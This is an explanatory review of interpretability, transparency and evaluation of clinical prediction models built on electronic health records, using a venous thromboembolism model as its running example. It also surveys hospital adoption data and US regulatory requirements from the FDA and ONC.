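# Interpretability and transparency of clinical decision-support models built on electronic health records

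## Prediction models in the patient record and how they are judged

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop one. Hospitals use these models to get early warning of sepsis, blood clots, readmission or death. The models run on electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of patients' diagnoses, drugs, tests, vital signs and notes. The warning usually reaches a nurse or doctor as a score or an alert on the screen. Clinical decision support is the general name for software that does this.

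These models range from formulas short enough to print on a card to neural networks with up to a billion adjustable parameters. Many clinicians, methodologists and regulators prefer models whose workings a person can read, or at least want developers to document how a model works, which patients' data it was trained on and how well it performs. A doctor who can see why a patient scored high can also notice when the reason makes no sense. But readable models may predict less accurately than those nobody can read.

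### What the record holds

Staff enter data in the record to treat patients and bill for treatment. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) ask whether data collected for these purposes are fit for other uses. The most visible problem is the amount of missing data.

In *A real-time prognostic model for venous thromboembolic events among hospitalized adults*, Tillman, Domenico and colleagues (2024) used data from 132,330 admissions to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville to predict venous thromboembolism, a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs, during the hospital stay. Heart rate was missing for 48.5% of the admissions, and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, for 85.7%. They replaced each missing value with the median of the recorded values.

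Replacing missing test results with the median can be harmful because tests don't go missing by accident. The Vanderbilt patients with known values were older, had more other illnesses and had a higher risk of clots. Domenico, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, call this informative presence, since a doctor is more likely to order a test when she already suspects an abnormal result. They kept the median anyway because a subtler method would probably need extra models running live to estimate the missing values. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses a separate neural network to fill the gaps among 39 blood measurements.

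Doctors' decisions about when to order tests can help predict patients' outcomes, sometimes better than the test results. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. Sicker patients also have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those with severe disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. Researchers who include only patients with complete records therefore study an unusually sick group. A model that uses test orders partly reflects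 how worried local doctors were about their patients, a relationship that may not hold at a hospital with different ordering habits.

Diagnoses come largely from billing codes. Tillman and colleagues used them for both the outcome and the illnesses among the model's inputs. One of the team checked 120 of the coded clots by hand and confirmed them all, which is reassuring about false entries but doesn't show how many clots the codes missed. The input codes are more worrying because they include diagnoses first made during the stay. Low blood oxygen is an input but also a common sign of a clot in the lung, so some of these codes may describe the event the model is supposed to predict. Methodologists call this data leakage. Even a few coding errors can matter. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared an automated study of pneumonia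 with a carefully checked one and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured mortality.

Treatment also affects the outcomes in the record. Doctors give blood thinners to patients they think are at risk, which prevents clots in some of them. Domenico and colleagues left preventive treatment out of the inputs for this reason. Such a model estimates the risk under the hospital's usual care, which is lower than the risk without preventive treatment.

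### From record to alert

*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of the Vanderbilt model, now named VTE-AI, in four Tennessee hospitals from October 2025 to September 2027.

Software automatically pulls 25 inputs from the record, including the type of admission, heart rate, a few blood values, coded illnesses and whether the patient has a central line (a catheter in a large vein). A formula turns these into a probability. From the second day in hospital, an alert appears when a clinician opens the orders screen if the probability is above 3.6%, the patient has no active order for a preventive blood thinner, and nobody has documented a reason to avoid one. The clinician can order the drug, disagree, enter a temporary or permanent contraindication, or note that the patient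 already gets adequate prevention. The alert can come back if the clinician only dismisses it or enters a temporary contraindication. Half of the eligible admissions get the alert and half get usual care.

A model developed on historical data works in a live system only if inputs such as "heart rate" mean the same thing in both. Domenico and colleagues matched each input to standard medical vocabularies, used the hospital's own identifiers where those vocabularies had gaps, and had clinicians check the result.

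Walsh and colleagues chose a threshold of 3.6% because it maximises the F1 score, a statistic that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of clots caught. Their reason is that clots are rare, which makes correct alerts especially valuable. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this method in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that a threshold needs medical grounds because it weighs the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of missing a patient who needs it. Treating everyone whose risk is above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. By the same arithmetic, a 3.6% threshold means accepting up to about 27. Blood thinners can cause bleeding, so doctors and patients have to judge whether that ratio is acceptable.

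### Logistic regression and the point score

VTE-AI is a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted patient characteristics and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is either a yes-or-no fact about the patient, coded as 1 or 0, or a measurement such as heart rate. Each b is a weight fitted to data from past patients, and b₀, the intercept, sets the risk for a patient whose x values are all zero. The second line converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1.

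An invented model for predicting blood clots in hospital patients has an intercept of −5 and weights of +1.0 for a prior clot, +0.7 for active cancer and +0.5 for a central line. A patient with none of these has z = −5 and a risk of about 0.7%. A patient with all three has z = −5 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5 = −2.8 and a risk of about 5.7%. A reader can check the sum, see that the prior clot adds the most to z, and calculate how the risk would change if the cancer entry were a mistake.

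Raising e to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the outcome multiply when that characteristic is present and the others stay the same. In the invented example, the odds ratio for a prior clot is about 2.7. In the real VTE-AI model, a central line has the strongest association with the outcome, with an odds ratio of 3.13. This does not show that the catheter alone raises the risk, because sicker patients are more likely to get central lines.

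Tillman and colleagues started with 82 candidate characteristics and reduced them to 25 using the LASSO, a fitting method that penalises large weights and so shrinks weak ones to exactly zero.

Doctors needed whole-number scores before computers did the adding, and many still use them. Dividing every weight in the invented model by the smallest (0.5) and rounding gives a bedside score in which a prior clot is worth 2 points, cancer 1 and a central line 1.

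| Invented patient | Risk by the formula | Points | Risk implied by the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factor | 0.7% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Central line | 1.1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Active cancer | 1.3% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Prior clot | 1.8% | 2 | 1.8% |
| Cancer and central line | 2.2% | 2 | 1.8% |
| All three | 5.7% | 4 | 4.7% |

Rounding introduces a small error at each step, and the error is largest at the highest scores. Scores used in practice lose more accuracy when they also divide measurements into categories, so that a patient just under an age limit gets no points and one just over it gets the full number. Tillman and colleagues avoided point scores because they considered such divisions arbitrary and a waste of data. Padua and Caprini, the established scores for clots, both use such categories. Caprini includes up to 36 items, and Vanderbilt's version of Padua still requires the clinician to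 add up the points by hand.

### Models that are harder to read

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a central line and, if so, whether C-reactive protein is above 100. Each branch ends with the share of past patients in that group who had a clot. A random forest grows hundreds of such trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their answers. A person can follow any one tree but not the average of hundreds, so analysts usually read a ranking of variables by how much each one helped to separate patients across all the trees. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that such a ranking does not show the direction of an effect, the value at which it begins, or how it interacts with other variables. Whether random forests are interpretable is disputed.

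Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, also consist of many trees, but these are small and grown one after another. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up all their contributions. A single tree is easy to print but nearly meaningless on its own, since the hundredth tree only makes sense as a correction to the ninety-nine before it. Rankings of variables are also available.

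Variable importance rankings need careful interpretation because they can differ between models fitted to the same data. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, Ko, French and colleagues (2026) fitted several types of model to the same Vanderbilt admissions. Logistic regression and XGBoost had the same top five variables, with the central line first. The random forest's top ten included temperature and chloride but not the central line. Ko and colleagues suspect that the rankings differ because importance is computed differently for each type of model, and they expect clinicians to wonder how chloride relates to clots.

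A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. The last unit often works like a logistic regression, except that its inputs are intermediate quantities from earlier layers rather than variables such as age or heart rate. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every weight, but no single weight corresponds to a clinical concept. Ko and colleagues did not rank the variables in their network, though methods that shuffle one input at a time and measure the drop in accuracy can produce a ranking for any model.

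The newest type is the EHR foundation model, a large neural network that learns from the event histories of many patients and can then make many kinds of predictions. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which the record company Epic built with Microsoft and Yale. The developers turned the records of 118 million patients into sequences of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict each next event from the ones before it. To estimate a patient's risk, the software repeatedly simulates possible futures from the patient's history. If a stroke occurs in 10 of 100 simulated futures, the estimated risk of stroke is about 10%. One test used 25 futures for each patient. A simple share of 25 can change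 only in steps of four percentage points, so estimating the risk of a rare outcome this way, such as a hospital-acquired blood clot, would require many more simulations.

Waxler and colleagues consider this a unique form of interpretability, because a clinician can study the events that lead to an outcome in the simulated futures. That would help her spot an implausible course of illness, but it would not show which entries in the patient's history raised the risk, or by how much, as the weights of a logistic regression do.

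Epic's *About Cosmos* calls the model Curiosity. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that twenty health care organisations were working to validate it in August 2026 and that Epic, which has 43.7% of the acute-care market, plans to release it in its record software in March 2027.

Simpler models are easier to deploy as well as to interpret. Ko and colleagues note that at Vanderbilt, logistic regression and some random forests run inside the Epic record as plain formulas, while XGBoost and neural networks need an external cloud system.

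### Discrimination, calibration and correct alerts

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. For a model that predicts clots, the C statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a clot was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of cases flagged against the share of non-cases flagged. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VTE-AI reached 0.891 on the admissions used to fit its weights and 0.897 on later ones. The Caprini and Padua scores reached 0.56 and 0.59 in *Ability of Caprini and Padua risk assessment models to predict venous thromboembolism* (2024), a nationwide study of US veterans. These figures are not strictly comparable with VTE-AI's, because the veterans' study counted clots up to 90 days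 after admission and VTE-AI predicts only those during the stay.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about five should have the outcome. The C statistic, or AUROC, depends only on how the model ranks patients, so calibration does not affect it. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would stay the same, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. The unaltered model had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Analysts usually check calibration with a plot of predicted against observed risk, and may add the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when a model's high risks are too high and its low risks too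 low. A simple refit of the final probabilities often corrects poor calibration but cannot improve the ranking.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 72%. Ko and colleagues applied a threshold of 2% to their logistic regression for clots. It flagged 6,508 of 62,546 admissions, and 9.2% of the flagged patients had a clot. The two models discriminate about equally well. Their positive predictive values differ mainly because almost half of the women assessed with ADNEX had cancer, while 14 in every 1,000 admissions led to a clot.

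The alerts caught 69% of the clots, and the flagged patients had nearly seven times the average risk, but there were ten false alerts for each correct one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend weighing such trade-offs by net benefit. This is the share of patients with a correct alert minus the share with a false one, after multiplying the latter by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. The figures of Ko and colleagues give a net benefit of about 7.6 per 1,000 admissions, compared with zero for alerting on nobody and about −6 for alerting on everybody. These results are calculated from old records, so a trial is needed to find out whether patients have fewer clots when doctors see the alerts.

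### Interpretability and the terms around it

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its whole calculation. Tillman and colleagues published the weights of VTE-AI, so a doctor can recompute any patient's risk.

A post hoc explanation uses a second method to explain a model that people cannot read directly. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 15% where the average is 10%. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, might add two percentage points for age and four for blood pressure, and subtract one for current drugs. These contributions account for the difference from the average but don't show how the model calculated the 15%.

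Transparency means disclosing how developers built a model, which patients' data they used, what the model is for and how well it performs. Tillman and colleagues report the hospital, the dates, how they handled missing values and the model's performance by age, sex, race and type of admission. A company could publish all this about a neural network, making it transparent but no easier to understand. It could also keep a ten-line formula secret. Laws and official guidance define transparency in their own ways.

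Robustness is how well a model's performance holds when patients, care or record-keeping change. VTE-AI was fitted on admissions from 2018–2020 and tested on admissions from 2021–2022. Between the two periods, trauma cases rose from 1.9% to 7.5% of admissions and clots from 9.0 to 13.8 per 1,000, but the C statistic did not fall. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a later period or another place, and this test covered only a later period. A different hospital is a harder test, and Domenico and colleagues planned one at Duke University.

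A finding is reproducible if others get the same result from the same data and code, or a consistent one from new data. Ko and colleagues release their patient data only on reasonable request because the data are sensitive, and Walsh and colleagues plan to publish their code but no individual records. An outside group therefore cannot simply download the Vanderbilt admissions and rerun the analysis. It can apply the published weights to its own patients, but if the results disagree, it will be hard to tell whether the original work contains an error or the hospitals differ.

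## Surveys of which models are used and what clinicians ask for

Researchers, hospitals and bedside clinicians might each favour simple models, and the evidence for each group comes from different sources. Reviews of published papers show which models researchers build, and surveys of hospital executives show which ones hospitals install. The evidence on what clinicians want comes from interviews and questionnaires, and is the thinnest of the three.

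### Model types in published research

Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, searched five literature databases for papers from 2009 to 2019 that used EHR data to predict a later outcome for individual patients. They found 422 papers, which described 579 models and drew on records from 38 countries. Of the models, 404 (70%) used regression, a family of methods that includes logistic regression.

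Regression's share of new models fell from about three-quarters in 2009–2014 (104 of 135) to two-thirds in 2015–2019 (300 of 444). Ensembles, such as random forests, rose from 6% to 19% and neural networks from 1% to 5%. But the number of new models per year grew from 4 in 2009 to 173 in 2019, so researchers still published nearly three times as many regression models in the later period as in the earlier one.

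Most of these regression models had few variables. Among papers from the later period that reported the number of variables in the final model, the median was 10, and the middle half of the models had between 6 and 18. A person can follow a sum of that length, but regression models are not always this easy to follow, since hardly anyone could check a logistic regression with 500 weights by eye.

The count probably understates how common complex models are. Yang and colleagues left out papers whose main aim was to improve methods, and new kinds of neural network often appear first in such papers. Their search also ended in November 2019, before foundation models like Epic's appeared.

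Reviews of machine-learning studies report a very different mix of models because they select different studies. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 but excluded any that used only regression, so they could not measure how common regression is. Andaur Navarro et al. (2022), in *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, counted 522 models in the same studies. The most common type, at 16.5%, was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates patients with the outcome from those without it. Yang and colleagues found that support vector machines made up only about 1% of EHR models.

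Some researchers also call logistic regression machine learning. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* covers 152 models from 62 cancer papers published in 2019. Single decision trees and logistic regression each made up 18% of the models, compared with 15% for random forests and 12% for neural networks. More than a third of the models were therefore of a type that a person can read if the model is small enough.

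*Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, a 2025 review of 49 models that their developers described as AI, found the same pattern, with random forests and logistic regression used most often. However, only 15 of the models were built on EHR data and only two papers tested a model in primary care, so the review is weak evidence about general practice.

Published models are also a poor guide to the ones that hospitals run. In *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020) searched for papers about models that clinicians were using inside the record. They screened 3,393 articles and kept 44. This 1% can't be read as a deployment rate, because many of the screened articles had nothing to do with a finished model, and hospitals can install a vendor's model without anyone writing a paper about it. But 44 is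 far fewer than the 422 development papers that Yang and colleagues found.

### What US hospitals say they use

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology, and since 2023 has asked about predictive models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the US health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive models in their record system or launched from it, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used them to predict risks for inpatients. Many also used them for administrative work, with 61% using them for billing and 67% for scheduling.

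Among the hospitals with predictive models, 80% had some from the company that sells their record system, 52% from another company and 50% from their own staff (hospitals could give more than one answer). Of the hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% had predictive models, compared with 50% of the others. A hospital that switches on its vendor's model also accepts whatever type of model the vendor chose, so the 80% figure reflects convenience more than a preference for simple or complex methods.

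The questionnaire separates "machine learning" from "other non-machine learning predictive models", with the intensive-care severity score APACHE IV as an example of the second group. This distinction does not match the one between unreadable and readable models. One hospital's information officer might classify a LASSO regression such as VTE-AI as machine learning, and another might not.

With that reservation, the 2025 answers suggest that hospitals use both machine-learning and non-machine-learning models. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) reports that 52.0% of hospitals used machine-learning models both inside and outside the record system, and 45.9% used non-machine-learning models in both places. Both figures exclude hospitals that had such models in only one of the two places. Neither figure suggests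 that hospitals have abandoned conventional statistical models or clearly prefer them.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 66% of 2,203 hospitals used a predictive model in 2025, whether inside or outside the electronic health record, and 57% used one inside it. Record vendors were again the most common source (74%), followed by third parties (68%) and the hospitals' own staff (55%). The drop from 71% in 2024 to 57% may not reflect a real decline in use, because the 2025 questionnaire asked separately about tools inside and outside the record, and Chang and colleagues had removed hospitals that answered "don't know" before calculating their percentages.

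### Checking a model on the hospital's own patients

The survey also covers whether hospitals tested their models on local data for accuracy, such as the share of cases a model detects, and for bias, such as false alarms being more common in one racial group than in another. The table gives the answers Chang and colleagues report from hospitals with predictive models.

| Local check | 2023 | 2024 |
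|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after installation, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after installation, at least a few models | not asked | 79% |

Lower figures have had more publicity. According to a University of Minnesota summary of a *Health Affairs* paper, which used the 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported the same numbers. They almost match the "all or most" rows for 2023, so they probably leave out hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. Counting those hospitals as having checked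 accuracy lowers the share that had not from about four in ten to about two in ten.

Even the higher figures are weak evidence that the checks were thorough, because a hospital that compared one month of alerts with patient outcomes could give the same answer as one that ran a full external validation. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know how many models their hospital had checked for accuracy, and 21% did not know how many it had checked for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 16.8% were unsure in 2024 who had developed their models, up from 1.0% in 2023. A respondent who cannot name the developer is unlikely to have studied the model's formula, though a colleague may have.

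Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test their predictive models for accuracy. Among hospitals with such models, 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of them in 2024, compared with 76% of those in a larger system. Independent hospitals were also less likely to have models at all (37% against 86%).

One person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, filled out the survey behind these percentages. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent, the kinds of hospitals least likely to use such models. Both teams gave extra weight to respondents that resembled the missing hospitals, but this cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The estimates also depend on which answers researchers keep. From the same two years of the survey, Huang and colleagues calculated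 that 73% to 76% of hospitals used predictive models, while Chang and colleagues calculated 66% and 71%.

### What clinicians ask for

A doctor who asks for a transparent model might want to see the calculation, to know why a particular patient scored high, or to have evidence that the model works at her own hospital. Published weights show the calculation, and a post hoc explanation offers reasons for a single prediction. Evidence that the model works locally requires a test on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can run this test on any type of model without understanding how it computes its predictions.

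Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, summarise qualitative research with health professionals about software for medication reviews, in which a clinician goes through all of a patient's drugs. The professionals were sceptical of complex "black-box" models and strongly preferred "transparent/explainable systems". That phrase combines two requests, to be able to recompute a score and to be given reasons for it. Aslam and colleagues add that the professionals placed a high value on understanding and trusting the basis of a recommendation, which sounds more like a request for reasons. They do not mention any demand for local proof, but that may only reflect the topic, since people in interviews mostly talk about what the interviewer raises.

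Their summary also omits the number of participants. This matters less for exploratory research into how people think than it would for a poll, but it means readers cannot tell what share of clinicians "strongly preferred" represents.

Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a poll, without giving the number of respondents, in which 84% of physicians said that proper training on the AI tools in use was important if they were to adopt AI, while only 12% of clinicians used AI to help with diagnosis. They take this as a reason for medical researchers to learn explanation methods, but the 84% figure supports only the weaker claim that physicians consider training important. A course could teach doctors what a score means, when it tends to fail and what to do about an alert without showing them how the model works, whether the model is a ten-line formula or a neural network. The poll also concerned AI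 tools in general, not risk scores based on health records.

A survey that only asks doctors what they want lets them request a model that is readable, accurate and locally tested, along with training, without choosing among these. It would measure their preferences better if it made them choose, for example, between a readable model that catches 65 of every 100 clots and an unreadable one that catches 70. Even then, their answers might differ from how they respond to alerts on a busy ward, which would take an experiment to find out.

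Hospital practice is better documented than what clinicians ask for, and it leans towards local testing. In 2024, most hospitals with predictive models reported testing all or most of them for accuracy on their own data. The survey had no question about whether anyone could interpret the models, so it can't be used to compare demand for local testing with demand for interpretability. It also records decisions by the institution, and a hospital's committee may have seen local test results that the nurse who gets the alert has not.

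### Practical reasons for choosing a simple model

Small samples are the best-documented reason. A flexible model trained on few examples picks up chance patterns that disappear in new patients. Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged a study too small if it had fewer than ten patients with the outcome for each candidate parameter. In the later period covered by Yang and colleagues, models started from a median of 46 candidate variables, which by this rule requires at least 460 patients with the outcome. A quarter of the models had 199 or fewer patients with the outcome.

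Yet researchers seem to use complex methods even when their samples are small. In the 152 machine-learning studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined, 85 of the models (56%) fell short of the ten-per-parameter rule. And some researchers choose simple models even when they have plenty of data. Aslam and colleagues trained three types of model on 570,125 older patients in English primary care records and recommended the LASSO regression because its predicted risks were better calibrated and because clinicians can understand it.

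Scores that a doctor can add up at the bedside have an advantage where no software calculates them, as with the Padua score at Vanderbilt. Where software collects the inputs, as it does for VTE-AI, a longer formula doesn't add to the doctor's workload. In 2024, 29% of US hospitals reported no predictive model in their record system, so scores that can be added up by hand still have an advantage there.

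The evidence that simple models are easier to install comes mostly from single hospitals, such as Vanderbilt, which uses an external cloud system for complex models. If such obstacles made a large difference nationally, hospitals without a big technical staff should lag less in using simple models than complex ones. Chen and Yan instead found nearly equal gaps between independent hospitals and those in larger systems. After they adjusted for size, location and other characteristics, hospitals in larger systems were 39.5 percentage points more likely to use machine-learning models both inside and outside the record, and 38.2 points more likely to use non-machine-learning ones. The survey's categories are too loose to settle the matter.

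The claim that simple models are easier to update is largely unsupported. Re-estimating ten weights is less work than retraining a large network, but the most common repair, refitting the final probabilities, works the same way for any type of model.

The claim that people choose regression because it is familiar is also mostly asserted rather than shown. Doctors see odds ratios throughout the medical literature, and they and many researchers may plausibly choose regression because they know it. The high share of regression in published studies is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with regression being accurate enough for the task. Researchers often don't say why they chose a method, and the review of cancer models found a stated reason for only 66 of 152.

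There is even less evidence on liability. The argument is that a doctor or hospital facing a lawsuit could more easily defend a decision based on a calculation that a court can follow. The closest question in the hospital survey was who is accountable for evaluating models, which concerns checks inside the hospital rather than who pays when a model harms a patient. In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive models named a special committee, 60% named department heads, and about three-quarters named more than one party.

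## What laws and official guidance require

Most of the American, European and British rules described here require information about a model, but they differ in who must supply it and who can see it. None of them requires anyone to use a model that a person can read. US device law comes closest to favouring readable models, because a developer can avoid federal review if doctors can check the basis of the software's advice for themselves.

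### The exemption from US device law

In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective before a company sells it. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion, which comes from section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision support software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

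1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
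4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Congress did not mention formulas, weights or types of model in the fourth criterion. The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the calculation, or the facts about the patient and the medical evidence that support the advice. A doctor advised to consider a blood thinner can judge that advice from the patient's chart without seeing a formula.

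FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from September 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance does not bind companies, but it describes when FDA is likely to treat their product as a device. FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's intended use, users and patients. They should also list the inputs, how to obtain them and the quality required. FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic or methods, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data.

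A company could supply nearly all of this for a neural network, but it would have difficulty explaining the logic in plain language. "The network learned from 500,000 admissions to recognise patients who later developed a clot" describes a method, but it would not help a doctor decide whether to believe a particular patient's score. For a logistic regression, the company could print the weights. FDA does not require that the doctor be able to recompute the score, so whether a neural network's explanation would be enough depends on how much detail the agency expects about the logic.

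The 2026 guidance also changed how FDA treats urgent decisions. In 2022 the agency dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion, as a question of what kind of recommendation the software gives. It now deals with urgency under the fourth, reasoning that a doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to review the basis of the advice. The exemption therefore depends on the conditions in which people use the software as well as on its documentation, and software with a readable formula does not qualify if its users have no time to read it.

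FDA also relaxed its reading of the third criterion. In 2022 it held that a risk score for a specific disease was too specific to count as a recommendation. Under that reading, almost every model in this field would have been a device, however simple. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

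Two examples illustrate the fourth criterion. VTE-AI, the Vanderbilt clot model, is a logistic regression with published weights, and doctors have some time to decide whether to order a preventive blood thinner. A sepsis alert built on a neural network relies on a model doctors cannot interpret, and sepsis needs urgent treatment. Using a logistic regression for sepsis and a neural network for clots would separate the effect of readability from the effect of urgency.

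| Tool | Time to decide | Can the doctor review the basis? | Likely result under the fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot risk, logistic regression | Hours | Yes, if the alert shows the inputs and their weights | Passes |
| Clot risk, neural network | Hours | Partly: she can see the inputs and test results but not how the inputs combine | Uncertain |
| Sepsis alert, logistic regression | Minutes | Not in the time available | Fails |
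| Sepsis alert, neural network | Minutes | No | Fails |

Readability therefore matters only when the decision can wait. The law concerns what the software enables the professional to review, so an alert that showed only "high risk" would have trouble qualifying even if the model's weights were in a journal article. A tool that passes in the last column may still not be exempt. VTE-AI would have failed the third criterion in 2022 because it produces a risk for one disease, and whether it would pass now depends on how far FDA's relaxation extends. A sepsis alert that analysed a continuous signal from a bedside monitor would fail the first criterion.

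A tool that does not qualify for exemption from device regulation can still reach hospitals, but it needs FDA review. In April 2024 the agency authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning product that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results and other data in the record. Device law therefore makes non-urgent software cheaper to bring to market if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, but it does not ban opaque software.

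### The source attributes in certified record systems

A separate set of federal rules applies to companies that sell record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to participate in several Medicare programmes, so the large vendors all seek it.

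The programme's 2012 requirements already included showing users the source or bibliographic citation behind a piece of decision-support advice (ASTP/ONC, 2025). This suits a reminder based on a published guideline, but it is of little use for a model fitted to a hospital's records, since there may be no publication to cite.

ONC extended the idea to prediction models in its HTI-1 rule, published on 9 January 2024 (ONC, 2024). Companies had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule applies to "predictive decision support interventions", defined as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces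 New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Companies did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to provide the information.

The definition applies regardless of a model's complexity, so a short logistic regression needed the same documentation as a neural network. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition also applies regardless of risk level and intended use. The examples in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) range from ASCVD, a ten-year risk score for heart disease and stroke, to large language models. They include the intensive-care score APACHE IV, which is the hospital survey's example of a model that is not machine learning.

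ONC calls the entries in this documentation source attributes, and most people call the documentation a model card. The certification criterion, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), lists 31 source attributes for predictive tools.

| Subject | Entries | What the developer had to state |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Name and contact details, who funded the work, what the output is and what kind of output it is |
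| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinical decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Situations or patients it is unsuitable for, known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Who was included in the training data, whether inputs include characteristics such as race or sex, how representative and relevant the data are |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
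| External validation | 4 | Where and by whom the tool was tested on other data, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data and in external data, and any studies of the effect on outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often validity and fairness are checked after installation, and the results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the tool is updated and how problems are corrected |

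None of the 31 entries on the card gives the type of model, its weights or a full list of its inputs. A hospital could have read a complete card without learning whether the tool was a ten-line formula or a random forest. It would have learned whether the developer had tested the tool elsewhere, which is closer to the evidence a safety committee needs.

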